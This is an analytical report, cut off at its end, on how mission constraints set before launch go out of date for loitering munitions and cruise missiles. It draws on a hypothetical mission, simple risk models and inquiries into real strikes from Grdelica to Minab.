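# Out-of-date mission constraints on loitering and autonomous weapons after launch

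## Mission constraints written before launch and how they go out of date

A loitering munition is an explosive drone that circles an area, finds or receives a target, and destroys itself in striking it. Some loitering munitions, and several older kinds of weapon, can work autonomously, meaning that after a person activates them, they select and strike a target without further human action. People therefore make most of the choices beforehand by writing mission constraints, which restrict where, when, against what or how often the weapon may strike. They base these constraints on what they know of the area at the time, but civilians, soldiers and vehicles keep moving afterwards. A constraint is stale when it no longer fits the facts it was based on but the weapon still applies it. If the weapon has also lost its radio link, nobody can correct the constraint.

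Outdated constraints were a small problem for early autonomous weapons. *Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), a study for the peace organisation PAX, gives the example of Goalkeeper and Phalanx, which shoot down incoming projectiles. These weapons stay in one place with their users beside them, so the users can see the surroundings change and adjust the weapons or switch them off. A drone that flies away for hours has neither advantage. Bode and Watts, two scholars of warfare, found that current loitering munitions for use against people stay in the air for between 15 minutes and six hours and have a range of 5 to 50 kilometres. Most manufacturers state that an operator watches over a datalink and must approve the strike. But some models appear to have a latent ability to strike without that approval, and the usual example of a munition that can strike using only its sensors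 is the Israeli Harpy, which hunts radars.

### A three-hour search

In a hypothetical mission, an army expects enemy trucks and armoured carriers to pass through farmland east of a river, and its staff officers prepare a loitering munition to search for them for three hours. The officers set a boundary and allow the munition to strike only inside it. They add a no-strike list with the coordinates of a clinic, a school and a pumping station, each inside a safety circle of 300 metres. They also enter a target description, which specifies the vehicles' shape and heat pattern, and set the search to end at 12:30.

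The weapon relies on a target description, instead of a person, to recognise its target. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains that sensors measure such things as heat, shape and speed, and that a match between the readings and a generalised "target profile" triggers the strike. The user does not choose which vehicle will trigger the strike, and probably cannot know where or when it will happen.

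Each constraint rests on something the officers believed that morning. They based the boundary on their own troops being west of the river and the fields looking empty. They assumed the no-strike list was complete and expected anything that matched the target description to belong to the enemy. They set the time limit at 12:30 because trucks arriving after that would be too late to affect the day's fighting.

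| Time | Event | Age of the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 08:20 | A reconnaissance drone photographs the farmland, which looks empty of civilians | 0 |
| 08:50 | The officers finish writing the constraints | 30 min |
| 09:30 | They launch and activate the munition | 1 h 10 min |
| 09:50 | The radio link fails while the munition is still on its way | 1 h 30 min |
| 11:45 | The sensors match a truck to the target description and the munition strikes | 3 h 25 min |
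| 12:30 | The end time, had the munition found nothing | 4 h 10 min |

The last look is the last time a person or sensor checked the target area before people lost the ability to change the strike. In this example, it is the photograph taken at 08:20, because the link failed before the munition's camera reached the farmland. The information behind the flight was already 70 minutes old at launch.

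Engineers who study communication networks measure this as the age of information. *Age of Information* (Yates, Sun and colleagues, 2020) defines the age of an update with timestamp u as t − u at time t. The clock starts when the source generates the update, so the update is already old when it arrives. The age of the receiver's information then grows until a newer update arrives, when it drops to the time that update spent in transit. If the link had held and operators had sent a corrected boundary at 10:40, drawn from a photograph taken at 10:15, the boundary's age would have fallen to 25 minutes. If they had only sent the morning's file again with a new signature, its age would have stayed at 2 hours and 20 minutes.

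Constraints in the same mission can also differ in age. The boundary may be based on a photograph taken that morning, and the no-strike list on a database from the previous year. Kayser and Pletsch note that some existing weapons require the user to set rules and limits for every mission, while others come with several pre-programmed modes. The assumptions built into a pre-programmed mode may be far older than any photograph used to plan the mission.

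Targeting information can be badly out of date before launch, as a recent strike with an ordinary cruise missile, neither loitering nor autonomous, shows. On 28 February 2026 a Tomahawk hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and the attack killed at least 165 people. Just Security reported that a preliminary US military inquiry traced the strike to outdated intelligence. According to Samaa TV's *US probe finds targeting mistake behind Iran school strike*, the building had once been part of a neighbouring military base. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), citing CNN's sources, reported that officials had received repeated warnings to re-verify target intelligence that was years out of date. Because a cruise missile flies for a few hours at most, a validity period that began at launch would not have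 caught the problem.

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, gives a reason to write constraints early even though they go out of date. Careful moral and legal reasoning is slow and does not speed up under pressure, and attention drifts during long missions in which little happens, so Devitt argues that people should do this reasoning when they have time for it. The paper proposes an "advance control directive" for weapons, modelled on the advance care directive in medicine, in which people set down which treatment they want for a time when they can no longer decide. Commanders would write the control directive after working through the system's behaviour in simulation and exercises. This gives them time to reason carefully, but the longer they deliberate after last observing the area, the more time it has to change. Deliberating first and observing the area last would reduce this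 problem, at least for general rules that do not depend on recent images.

### Four ways a constraint goes stale

Civilians may enter the area. At 10:30 a family comes back to one of the farms to feed its animals. The farm is inside the boundary but not on the no-strike list, because nobody was living there at 08:20. The munition's sensors might detect the family. A heat camera can pick out people in an open field, but it can't see people under a roof or inside a car, or anyone who walks up from outside the frame during the final dive. Even detecting people makes no difference unless the designers wrote a rule that stops the attack when people appear.

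The target may move or change its use. A sensor can follow a vehicle as long as it stays in view, but once out of view, the vehicle could be anywhere in an area that grows by the minute. A change of use is much harder for a sensor to detect than movement. The ICRC paper describes a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle is a lawful target only while that use lasts. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for the states that discuss autonomous weapons under a United Nations weapons convention, describes a similar case, in which a bus carried troops but returned to purely civilian service before the strike. The bus keeps the same shape, engine heat and speed after the soldiers get off, so it fits a target profile made of those measurements as well as it did before.

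How quickly a target description goes out of date therefore depends on what it describes. Tanks, military radars and warships are what lawyers call military objectives by nature, and their status seldom changes between activation and strike. The status of a truck or a hotel can change within hours. The ICRC adds that a profile for utility trucks taken over by enemy soldiers could equally fit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. Partly for this reason, it wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to objectives by nature. This restriction would make it less likely that a target's status changes after activation, but it would not prevent other changes, such as a family stopping its car beside a tank.

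Friendly forces may move too. At 11:00 one of the army's companies crosses the river in pursuit of a retreating enemy and enters the farmland that the boundary marks as hostile. If both armies drive the same make of truck, the target description fits the company's vehicles. A captured tank also looks the same as it did before it changed hands. Onboard sensors could help if friendly vehicles carried a beacon or marking that the munition could read, but jamming strong enough to break the radio link might drown out the beacon as well.

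Finally, the purpose of the attack may lapse. The trucks mattered because they were carrying ammunition to an enemy assault, but the assault might collapse at 10:00, or a ceasefire might take effect at 11:00. Either event can make the trucks unlawful to attack, because an object is not a military objective if destroying it no longer offers a definite military advantage, however military it looks. A camera over the farmland would show no change. Better sensors would help most with people in open fields, but they would not help with a ceasefire. A ceasefire can affect the munition only through a message or through an end time that somebody set cautiously enough.

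### How fast a last look loses its value

A simple model, with invented numbers, puts figures on the arrival of civilians. Treat the farmland as either empty or occupied. While it is empty, civilians arrive at rate a; while it is occupied, they leave at rate b. Write p(t) for the chance that civilians are present at time t. That chance rises through arrivals, a(1 − p), and falls through departures, bp, so its rate of change is a − (a + b)p. Someone saw the area empty at time 0, which makes p(0) zero. The solution is

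p(t) = a/(a+b) × (1 − e^(−(a+b)t)).

The fraction a/(a+b) is the chance that civilians are present once arrivals and departures balance, and the second factor shows how far the chance has risen towards that level. If a is 0.2 per hour and b is 1 per hour, civilians arrive after an average of five empty hours, stay for an average of one hour, and are present about 17% of the time over the long run. If the last look found civilians, the chance starts at 100% and falls to the same 17%.

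| Age of the last look | Chance of civilians if the area looked empty | Chance if the area looked occupied |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4% | 78% |
| 1 hour | 12% | 42% |
| 3 hours | 16% | 19% |
| Very long | 17% | 17% |

In the invented area, a 15-minute-old photograph still strongly affects the estimate of civilian presence, removing a little under half of the uncertainty. A three-hour-old photograph removes less than a thousandth, so an empty one and a crowded one lead to nearly the same estimate. The commander is left with the area's usual level of civilian presence, which the photograph did not supply. Yates and colleagues show more generally that an old sample's information about the present never increases with age if the process is stationary and Markov (its chance of changing depends only on its present state, and the rates stay constant) and the timing of observations does not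 depend on what is happening in the process.

The model also converts a tolerance for risk into a validity period, after which a constraint and the permission to strike under it lapse unless someone renews them. For a commander who accepts a 5% chance that civilians are present, this period is about 18 minutes. It should be counted from the photograph, so the permission lapses at 08:38, before the officers have finished writing. Counting from launch would wrongly extend the permission to 09:48, when the photograph is 88 minutes old and the chance that civilians are present is about 14%. A commander with this tolerance cannot fly the mission on the morning's photograph and needs to check the area again much closer to the strike.

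With a tolerance of 20%, the validity period never ends, because the chance never gets that high. A commander with that tolerance would have accepted the strike without any photograph. The model makes the choice of tolerance explicit but cannot determine which one is right.

The 18-minute period depends mostly on the arrival rate, a. If a doubles to 0.4, the period shrinks to about 8 minutes. If civilians stay twice as long (b = 0.5), it shrinks only to about 16 minutes, although the long-run level rises from 17% to 29%. The chance that civilians are present also rises with the size of the area. If one boundary contains four such stretches of farmland, each independent of the others, the chance reaches 16% after 15 minutes. The ICRC likewise warns that changes become more likely and larger when the area is larger, the operation is longer or the situation is more dynamic.

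The 16% at three hours is the chance that civilians are present at that moment. The chance that they arrive at least once during the three hours is 45%. The lower figure is closer to the risk of harm because a munition strikes at a single moment, but the law requires commanders to foresee changes over the whole period, so they have to take the higher figure into account.

One serious weakness of the model is that it ignores the daily rhythms of real places. If a market opens at ten, the arrival rate jumps at ten, and a photograph from 11:45 yesterday may be a better guide to 11:45 today than one from 08:20 this morning. The theorem rules out older information being more useful than newer information only because it assumes constant rates.

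Shelling may drive a village's residents onto the road within minutes, and military trucks use the same road. In the model, civilians arrive independently of the target, but the munition strikes when a vehicle comes along. Where soldiers and refugees share a road, the chance that civilians are present during the strike can be well above 17%.

People also arrive in groups, but the model records only whether anyone is present, so one shepherd counts as much as a bus with sixty passengers. An area crossed by an occasional full bus can have the same average number of civilians as one crossed more often by people walking alone. The area with the bus will look safer in the table because it is occupied less often, but accidents there will be far worse.

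The starting point is also uncertain, because an area that looks empty in a photograph may have people indoors. If there is a 5% chance that the photograph missed someone, the commander's tolerance is used up at time 0. A real staff would also have to estimate a and b, probably from days of watching, while the war keeps changing both. The 18-minute figure should therefore be read as an illustration of how short the period can be, even in a place that is empty most of the time.

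### Three remedies

Armed forces and lawmakers have tried three remedies for constraints that go out of date after launch. The first is to send the weapon new instructions. An in-flight update changes its target or constraints, and a recall orders it to break off, return, divert or self-destruct, but both need a working link and someone with newer information. The second is an expiry time, after which the weapon no longer has permission to strike. This requires only an onboard clock and a sensible choice of when to start it. The third is a default-to-abort rule, which stops the attack unless a stated condition is met, such as the arrival of a fresh order, so the attack ends if the link is lost rather than continuing under old constraints.

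## Air strikes in which civilians arrived after the last look

The farmland example used invented arrival rates. Inquiries into real air strikes give actual times for how long civilians took to arrive, some of them very short. In most of these strikes, crews or analysts were watching the target on live video and could still hold back a weapon, which nobody can do once a loitering munition has lost its link.

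### The train at Grdelica

On 12 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an aircraft attacked a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in eastern Serbia. A five-carriage passenger train was crossing at about 11:40, and two bombs hit it, killing at least 10 people and injuring at least 15. These figures come from the committee that reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia.

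The crew released the first bomb from many miles away and guided it by watching the bridge on a five-inch screen. General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, told reporters that the person guiding it was staring at the aim point and saw a flash of movement less than a second before impact, too late to steer the bomb elsewhere. Ekkehard Wenz, a German who analysed the cockpit video, argued that the crew had considerably longer. The committee thought that even on Wenz's estimate, the person guiding the bomb probably had less than seven or eight seconds, and was likely doing several things at once in a fast aircraft.

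The speed of the video may explain part of this disagreement. Amnesty International's *NATO Intervention in Yugoslavia, “Collateral Damage” or Unlawful Killings?* reports that, according to a German newspaper, NATO had shown the film at three times its real speed. NATO's spokesman said analysts sped the tapes up because they had so many to get through. At that speed, seven seconds of warning last little more than two on screen.

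If Clark was right, the train came into the picture after the last look, although the camera was still transmitting. If Wenz was right, it appeared a few seconds earlier, and the controller missed it or could not react. Either way, a live picture was not enough, because a person must also notice the change while the falling bomb still has room to turn. Trains run on known tracks and often to a timetable, so planners can learn about some of the danger before the last seconds of video.

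By the time of the second bomb, the controller knew about the train. The bridge was still standing, so the aircraft circled back and the controller chose an aim point at the opposite end from where the train had come. But the first explosion had pushed the train forward, and its smoke, along with cloud, covered the bridge as the second bomb approached. That bomb also hit the train. The controller's information about the train's position had gone out of date within minutes, and the short bridge, which the committee cited as an estimated 50 metres long, left little margin for error.

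The committee considered the bridge a lawful target and found that the crew had not attacked the train deliberately. It did not see enough basis to investigate the first bomb. Its members disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless with the second bomb but agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate the incident.

### Eight hours of watching in Kabul

The American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 followed a much longer period of observation, eight hours according to The Intercept (2021). Three days after an attack on US forces, a strike cell in Qatar was looking for plots against the evacuation from the city's airport. According to Janes, the cell mistook an aid worker, Zamarai Ahmadi, for a threat and followed his car through the city. The general commanding US ground forces at the airport approved the launch of a Hellfire missile, which killed Ahmadi, two other men and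 seven children.

The team made two mistakes. The first was about who Ahmadi was. *“Mistakes” in War*, a law article that the journalist Azmat Khan co-wrote, lists some of the actions that the team read as signs of an attack: loading a package carefully, stopping at a Taliban checkpoint, and opening and shutting a gate. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general who investigated the strike, blamed confirmation bias and failures of communication. He explained that once people think someone is suspicious, they see everything that person does in that light. Watching for eight hours did not correct the mistake, because it gave the team more ordinary behaviour to misread. The team would have killed an innocent man even if nobody else had been in the courtyard.

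Said also found that video from two minutes before the launch showed a child in the compound. CBS News reported that nobody noticed the child at the time. In The Hill's *Pentagon review finds no criminal negligence in Afghan drone strike*, Said called the video the first confirmation that children were there, and added that the child was "100 percent not obvious" even to an image analyst. The missile killed seven children, so the others either came into view during the last two minutes or were already there but hidden from the camera.

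The child appeared before the crew fired the missile, so they had time to hold it back. The footage was only seconds old, but nobody had recognised that it showed a child. A loitering munition that scans for people before diving would face the same difficulty. Even with a current image, its software would have to detect a child whom trained analysts found only when they reviewed the recording.

Following a car also makes it harder to keep track of bystanders. The team had watched one vehicle for eight hours, but the people in danger were those near it when the missile landed, and the car passed different people on every street. When Ahmadi turned in at the family home, the team had little time to check the new place for bystanders.

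Said found no violation of law and no negligence, and called the strike an honest mistake. Said's recommendations included adding someone to the strike team to argue against its assumptions. Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that Said also wanted a review of how strike cells assess whether civilians are present. Said repeatedly warned against drawing wider lessons from a "very unique" strike, which the team had carried out under time pressure and a high threat. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argued that Said's own account raised questions about the methods of the whole drone programme. Records of earlier strikes support that objection because they repeatedly show confirmation bias.

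### Counting causes across many strikes

Larry Lewis, a scientist at the American research organisation CNA, wrote Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013) for the US Joint Staff, drawing on four years of work on Afghanistan, Iraq and elsewhere. The report found that civilian casualties occur mainly when an attack on real enemies also hits civilians nearby, or when forces mistake civilians for enemies and attack them. Weapon malfunctions and other causes are much rarer. The armed forces had put great effort into reducing harm to bystanders and less into preventing misidentification, although misidentification was the primary cause in Afghanistan.

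Besides air strikes, that finding covers drivers whom soldiers shot at checkpoints because they did not respond to warnings, and people who looked suspicious because they were digging beside a road. Reliable casualty numbers for Afghanistan exist only from 2009, the eighth year of the war.

Later CNA studies used more cases. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2021) draws on several thousand incidents and distinguishes three types of collateral damage and two types of misidentification. CNA lists detecting "transient" civilians, people who are passing through, among the jobs that AI might do. A further CNA study (2024), based on more than 2,000 cases from two decades, names four general failures: breakdowns in communication and command, poor understanding of the civilian environment, bias and false assumptions, and not exploring ways to reduce harm. These categories sort cases by the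 mistake people made, not by how old their information was, so a strike in which civilians arrived late could fall under several of them.

Khan (2021), in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, gives figures for late arrivals. Khan sued for the US military's assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018, and obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866. The military had classed 216 of these as credible, meaning it judged that a strike had more likely than not harmed civilians. New York Times reporters visited the sites of 60 credible cases and about three dozen others. The table compares what the military recorded with what the reporters found. A dash marks a share that Khan does not report.

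| Factor | Credible cases in the records | Casualties in the records | Incidents at visited sites | Casualties at visited sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A civilian entered the frame between firing and impact | More than half | 10% | – | – |
| The military failed to detect civilians | A fifth | Slightly under a fifth | 37% | Nearly three quarters |
| The military mistook civilians for fighters | 4% | – | 17% | Nearly a third |
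| The strike set off other explosives | – | Nearly a third | – | Half |

The rows overlap because one strike can go wrong in several ways. In Hawija, Iraq, for example, a 2015 strike on a car-bomb factory set off the explosives inside and killed as many as 70 people, many of them from displaced families the planners had not known were there.

In at least 109 of the 216 credible cases, someone came into the frame after the weapon had left the aircraft. These strikes usually killed one or two people each, so they account for only a tenth of the casualties. Strikes that hit families asleep indoors are less frequent in the records but much deadlier.

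The records probably exaggerate how common late arrivals are compared with other causes. *“Mistakes” in War* points out that the military is most likely to identify these cases on its own. Someone who walks into the frame is on the recording, but people inside a building may be invisible before and after the strike. Lewis and a colleague raised a similar concern in a dissenting footnote to a 2018 study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, writing that the military should expect to undercount misidentifications when it has few troops on the ground. Lewis also tried to analyse the casualty assessments as a whole for that study, but the final report left out almost all of those findings.

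The visits to strike sites are also biased. Reporters could locate the exact point of impact and find survivors or witnesses in only 35 of the credible cases, and a strike that destroys a family's house is easier to trace than one that kills a stranger on a road. The figures from these visits are therefore better evidence that the military missed people than of how often it did.

These shares don't measure the risk of an individual strike. American forces carried out more than 50,000 air strikes in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan over about five years, but Khan's records cover only two of those countries and less than half of the known assessments. More importantly, they include only strikes that drew an allegation of harm. They would not normally include strikes in which a civilian walked into the frame and escaped unhurt, which would matter just as much for estimating how quickly an area changes.

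A recent look can also be too brief to be useful. Khan found that analysts sometimes relied on scans as short as 11 seconds. Shortly before 3 a.m. on 19 July 2016, American forces bombed what they believed were three staging areas for fighters at Tokhar in northern Syria. Survivors said about 200 villagers had walked to four houses at the edge of the hamlet every night for a month to shelter from the fighting. The reporters established that more than 120 civilians died, while the military's investigation put the number between seven and 24. Watching where people went over several evenings would have revealed more about those houses than a new image taken at 3 a.m., when everyone was indoors.

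Planners can also be too quick to assume that civilians have left. In March 2016, surveillance footage showed ten children playing near a suspected chemical weapons site in West Mosul. The planners classed the children as transient and expected a night strike to avoid them. One participant in the review objected that the children probably lived in or beside the compound, given local customs about where children may play. The strike went ahead, and the New York Times found that it killed 21 members of one family. In the farmland model's terms, the planners had assumed far too high a departure rate.

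### Strikes that crews called off

A crew that keeps watching the target can sometimes abort a strike when civilians appear. In March 2017, operators preparing to hit an Islamic State mortar position in Mosul twice aborted releasing a weapon because civilians had entered the frame. They released it on a later attempt, and shrapnel killed a man pushing a cart along the road. The two aborts show that the crew was checking carefully and willing to wait, but their checks could protect people only until release.

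A wider view would have helped in some cases. When American forces attacked an important target at a funeral in Mosul in February 2017, the two aircraft filming had both zoomed in on the target, a view that gives little warning of someone approaching. The strike harmed two other people. The military concluded in its review that nobody could have predicted their presence with reasonable certainty, but suggested using another aircraft to watch the surroundings. Surveillance drones were scarce at the time.

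In a much larger attack, the order to stop came late. On 14 April 1999, NATO aircraft bombed vehicles near Djakovica in Kosovo that included refugees on tractors. The ICTY committee gives a total of around 70 to 75 dead and about 100 injured. It reconstructed the following sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 10:30 | A pilot sees three dark green vehicles near a burning house and takes them for troop carriers |
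| About 11:10 | An F-16 bombs the leading vehicle |
| 12:16 | Another aircraft's target, a large convoy, is verified as military |
| 12:19 | That aircraft begins bombing the convoy |
| 12:35–12:45 | The first F-16 appears to drop three more bombs |
| About 12:40 | Someone raises a doubt, because Serbian forces do not usually travel in convoys that large |
| About 13:00 | An order suspends the attacks until someone can verify the target |

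The committee concluded that the attack ceased as soon as the crews became aware of civilians. That seems generous, because 20 minutes passed between the first recorded doubt and the order, although the doubt was about the size of the convoy and did not directly mention civilians. The check at 12:16 was wrong, even though it was made only three minutes before the bombs fell. The crews were looking down from about 15,000 feet, and NATO said that the vehicles looked military to the naked eye even though they looked like tractors in the cockpit video.

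In both Mosul and Djakovica, people withheld the next weapon but did not divert one already in flight. The law requires an attacker to cancel an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, but there is hardly any time to do so when a bomb is seconds from impact. A loitering munition could allow more time, since it may still be circling an hour after a family has entered the area. Cancelling the attack would still require a working link or a sensor that can recognise the change.

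The same difference makes it hard to extrapolate from these strikes. A three-hour search lasts 360 times as long as a half-minute bomb fall, but the chance that civilians are present at impact does not grow 360-fold, because people leave as well as arrive. The crews had also chosen moments when the area looked clear, and they aborted some releases when it did not. Their record suggests that hours without any contact would be considerably more dangerous, but it does not measure how much more.

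### Information that was old at launch

Some strikes hit civilians who had been in the same place for months or years. During the Kosovo campaign, an American bomber destroyed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. *"Mistakes" in War* says an outdated map led the crew to believe they were attacking a Yugoslav military procurement office. China and Serbia rejected this explanation. Marko Milanovic, a legal scholar cited in the article, considers the mistake honest but probably unreasonable, since many feasible precautions could have prevented it. Watching the building through the bomb's camera would have confirmed that the bomb was heading for the intended coordinates, but those coordinates were wrong.

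Commanders sometimes delay strikes deliberately, and the intelligence behind them ages in the meantime. In March 2017 the American-led coalition bombed several buildings in Tabqa, Syria. It had identified them long before, but waited until allied ground forces were advancing into the city, when the strikes would be most useful. The case for attacking one of two supposed headquarters rested on a single report from October 2016 that an Islamic State official had frequented it. The intelligence on a supposed weapons factory was ten and 28 months old, and showed that the building had previously been a bakery and food distribution centre. The final review, two days before the strikes, approved the targets anyway. The military later concluded that the strikes on the two supposed headquarters had killed ten civilians.

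The US records on the girls' school in Minab had been out of date for even longer. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that the data came from the Defense Intelligence Agency and that officers at US Central Command had used it to create the target coordinates. In September, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese report relaying American coverage, said that satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. The correction was therefore about seven years old by the time of the strike and had never reached the people choosing targets.

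Counts of the dead still differ. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg count of at least 123 children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, according to KEYT. Investigators delivered their findings to Central Command in April, but by September the Pentagon had not released them and the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

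Explanations of AI's role have also changed. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people for the error. By September, the reported findings included excessive reliance on Maven, a targeting platform made by Palantir. Both accounts can be true, because relying too heavily on software is a human mistake. Some Central Command staff had reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

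Yet The New Arab reports that the warnings CNN's sources described were alerts built into the Pentagon's target-development platform, and that officials ignored them for the sake of "expediency". If that is right, a warning was too weak a safeguard, and the platform should have blocked use of the target until someone checked it again. If Maven's users received no warning because they wrongly assumed that the software would produce one, the target record should have included the date of the last real check in every system that used it.

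## Tomahawk missiles: targets that move in flight and orders sent in flight

The Tomahawk that hit the school in Minab is one of a family of cruise missiles, small pilotless jets that fly to a target and explode. The US Navy has fielded them since the early 1980s. An early version searched for moving ships without a radio link, and later versions can receive new orders in flight. The family therefore shows how mission constraints go out of date after launch and how far new orders can correct them.

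### Searching for ships beyond the horizon

The Tomahawk anti-ship missile was an early example of the problem. In the 1970s Soviet warships carried missiles with a range of 250 miles. The sensors on a large American surface ship reached only about 30 nautical miles (56 km), and a submarine's about 10 (19 km), according to Holland's *Outlaw Shark*. To hit anything further away, a crew needed satellites, aircraft or listening stations to report where the target was. The Navy's Harpoon missile, with a range of about 60 miles, arrived before its target had gone far. The Tomahawk's longer flight gave its target much more time to move.

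GAO's *Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs*, a 1981 report by the US Congress's auditors, put the antiship Tomahawk's range at about 250 nautical miles. The missile entered service on surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983, according to a U.S. Naval Institute history. At about 500 knots, it takes about half an hour to fly 250 nautical miles.

The crew settled nearly everything before launch. Hatch, Luber and Walker's *Fifty Years of Strike Warfare Research at the Applied Physics Laboratory* describes how the ship's weapon control system built a picture of the reported ships, chose a search pattern and calculated the probability of success. The missile then flew low towards the target and began its radar search at a programmed distance, according to a training text on Navy Advancement. *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk* says that it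 followed a winding path, searching for enemy radar signals and using its own radar to lock on to a ship. The direction of flight and the start and pattern of the search were all mission constraints based on a sighting of a ship that had since moved.

Rear Admiral Walter Locke, who ran the programme, modelled the search on the scout bombers at the Battle of Midway in 1942. In a test in December 1976, Holland writes, the missile flew 175 nautical miles towards its target and then another 173 in a search pattern before finding it, 240 miles from the launch point. At 500 knots, that flight took about 42 minutes, compared with 29 for a straight flight. A 30-knot ship covers 6.5 nautical miles in the extra 13 minutes, so the search gave the target more time to get away.

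### How fast the search area grows

A ship that travels at speed v for time t can end up anywhere within a circle of radius vt around its last known position. The area of that circle is

A = π(vt)²,

so doubling the time quadruples the area. A 30-knot ship sighted at the moment of launch can be up to 15 nautical miles away when the missile arrives half an hour later, which gives an area of about 700 square nautical miles. If the sighting was already an hour old at launch, the ship has had 90 minutes. The radius is then 45 miles and the area about 6,400 square miles, nine times as large.

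Suppose there is one neutral ship for every 1,000 square miles of sea (an invented figure). The expected number of neutral ships in the area then rises from 0.7 to 6.4. Suppose also that the missile cannot tell ships apart and attacks the first one it meets. If N neutral ships and one target are scattered at random, the chance that it meets the target first is 1/(N + 1). N varies by chance around its expected value m, and averaging over that variation gives an overall chance of (1 − e^(−m))/m.

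The middle rows of the table use delays from Navy exercises of the 1970s and early 1980s. Holland reports that a submarine once received intelligence only six minutes after the detection. Hess and Holland write in *Before and After Outlaw Shark* that the delay was typically 20 minutes or more and that new reports came at most twice an hour. A crew that fired just before the next report was due could therefore be using a position at least 50 minutes old.

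| Age of sighting at launch | Age when the missile arrives | Radius (nautical miles) | Area (square nautical miles) | Expected neutral ships | Chance the first ship is the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 min | 15 | 707 | 0.7 | 72% |
| 6 min | 36 min | 18 | 1,018 | 1.0 | 63% |
| 20 min | 50 min | 25 | 1,963 | 2.0 | 44% |
| 50 min | 1 h 20 min | 40 | 5,027 | 5.0 | 20% |
| 1 h | 1 h 30 min | 45 | 6,362 | 6.4 | 16% |

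Real crews often knew more than this, because several reports in a row reveal a ship's course. If the target is sure to stay within a 60-degree fan, the area shrinks to a sixth. But a captain who suspects that someone has found the ship will probably turn.

An error in the target's initial position enlarges the area to be searched. A 1985 article published by the U.S. Naval Institute described a scheme for sending a scouting drone after an enemy 1,000 miles away. The radius of the drone's search circle was the initial error of 100 miles plus the distance the target could have sailed before the drone arrived. Even a 10-mile error would increase the radius of the first circle in the table from 15 to 25 miles and nearly triple its area.

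In the farmland example, an old photograph made it more likely that civilians had entered a fixed boundary. At sea, an old sighting also gives the crew a reason to enlarge the boundary. A larger search area is more likely to contain the target but also takes in more bystanders. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) describes a search pattern that covered how far the target could have moved since launch. If the sighting was already an hour old at launch, a circle calculated from launch would cover a ninth of the area where the ship might be.

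### Neutral ships and the missile's short career

The 1985 article opens with a near miss from May 1941, when the United States was still neutral. The Coast Guard cutter *Northland* was looking for survivors of torpedoed ships and came within six miles of the Royal Navy's battle with the German battleship *Bismarck*. British gunners took the cutter for one of *Bismarck*'s escorts and trained their guns on it, but someone identified it at the last moment. Nobody would be close enough to identify a ship that way for a missile hundreds of miles from its launcher. The article quotes evasive answers from people who saw no need to look, including "other shipping shouldn't be there."

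In the Navy's exercises, the data on ship positions was incomplete as well as old. Hess and Holland write that the sensors missed some of the other ships near the target, including ships that might draw the missile away. A crew could plan a search through water that looked clear on the display but had other ships in it. GAO reported that the Navy's own evaluation of tests and exercises in 1978 had found that its ability to target ships beyond the horizon was seriously limited and that it was especially weak at identifying ships. GAO also thought the testing lacked specific criteria for success and depended heavily on the chosen scenario.

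*Tomahawk Part 2*, a post on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, gives figures from a 1980s simulation. Of 139 missiles fired, 17 hit their intended target, 53 hit other enemy ships and eight hit neutral ships. The other 61 presumably hit nothing. If these figures are right, 12% of the missiles fired hit the intended target, against the Navy's goal of 90%, and about one in ten of those that hit a ship hit a neutral one. The post gives no source for the figures, so they deserve less weight than the exercises. It also points out that hitting another enemy warship is hardly a failure in wartime.

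Detecting enemy radar signals could help the missile tell a warship from a merchant ship, but only if the warship's radars were on. A captain could switch them off, though according to the post, crews tend to switch them on when they detect an incoming missile.

The Navy's information later improved greatly. Hess and Holland explain that a new satellite system and new receivers delivered reports in seconds and covered every ship on the surface, whether friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. But by the time the fleet had its full set of receivers, Soviet warships were sailing far from home much less often, and the Navy had converted most Tomahawks to attack targets on land. It never used the anti-ship version in combat. The later U.S. Naval Institute history instead attributes the anti-ship missile's short career to its slow speed and the difficulty of identifying and targeting distant ships.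 The two explanations fit different periods. Poor information held the missile back in its early years, and by the time the information improved, few of its intended targets remained.

Faster reports would have removed the delay before launch, but not the half hour of flight after it. In the table, even a missile launched at the moment of the sighting has a 28% chance of meeting a neutral ship first. Reducing that risk further required either a better way for the missile to recognise ships or newer information in flight.

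### A missile that can take new orders

Attacking buildings removed the problem of a moving target, but the surroundings could still change during the flight. Froggett (1992), a retired naval officer who had helped manage the cruise missile programme, wrote after the Gulf War that the land-attack Tomahawk does not see its target but "flies to a point in space and blows up." Its camera photographed the ground only to check the missile's position against a stored picture, and planners chose scenes that would stay the same. A crowd gathering beside the target would not have stopped the missile, and nobody could call it back.

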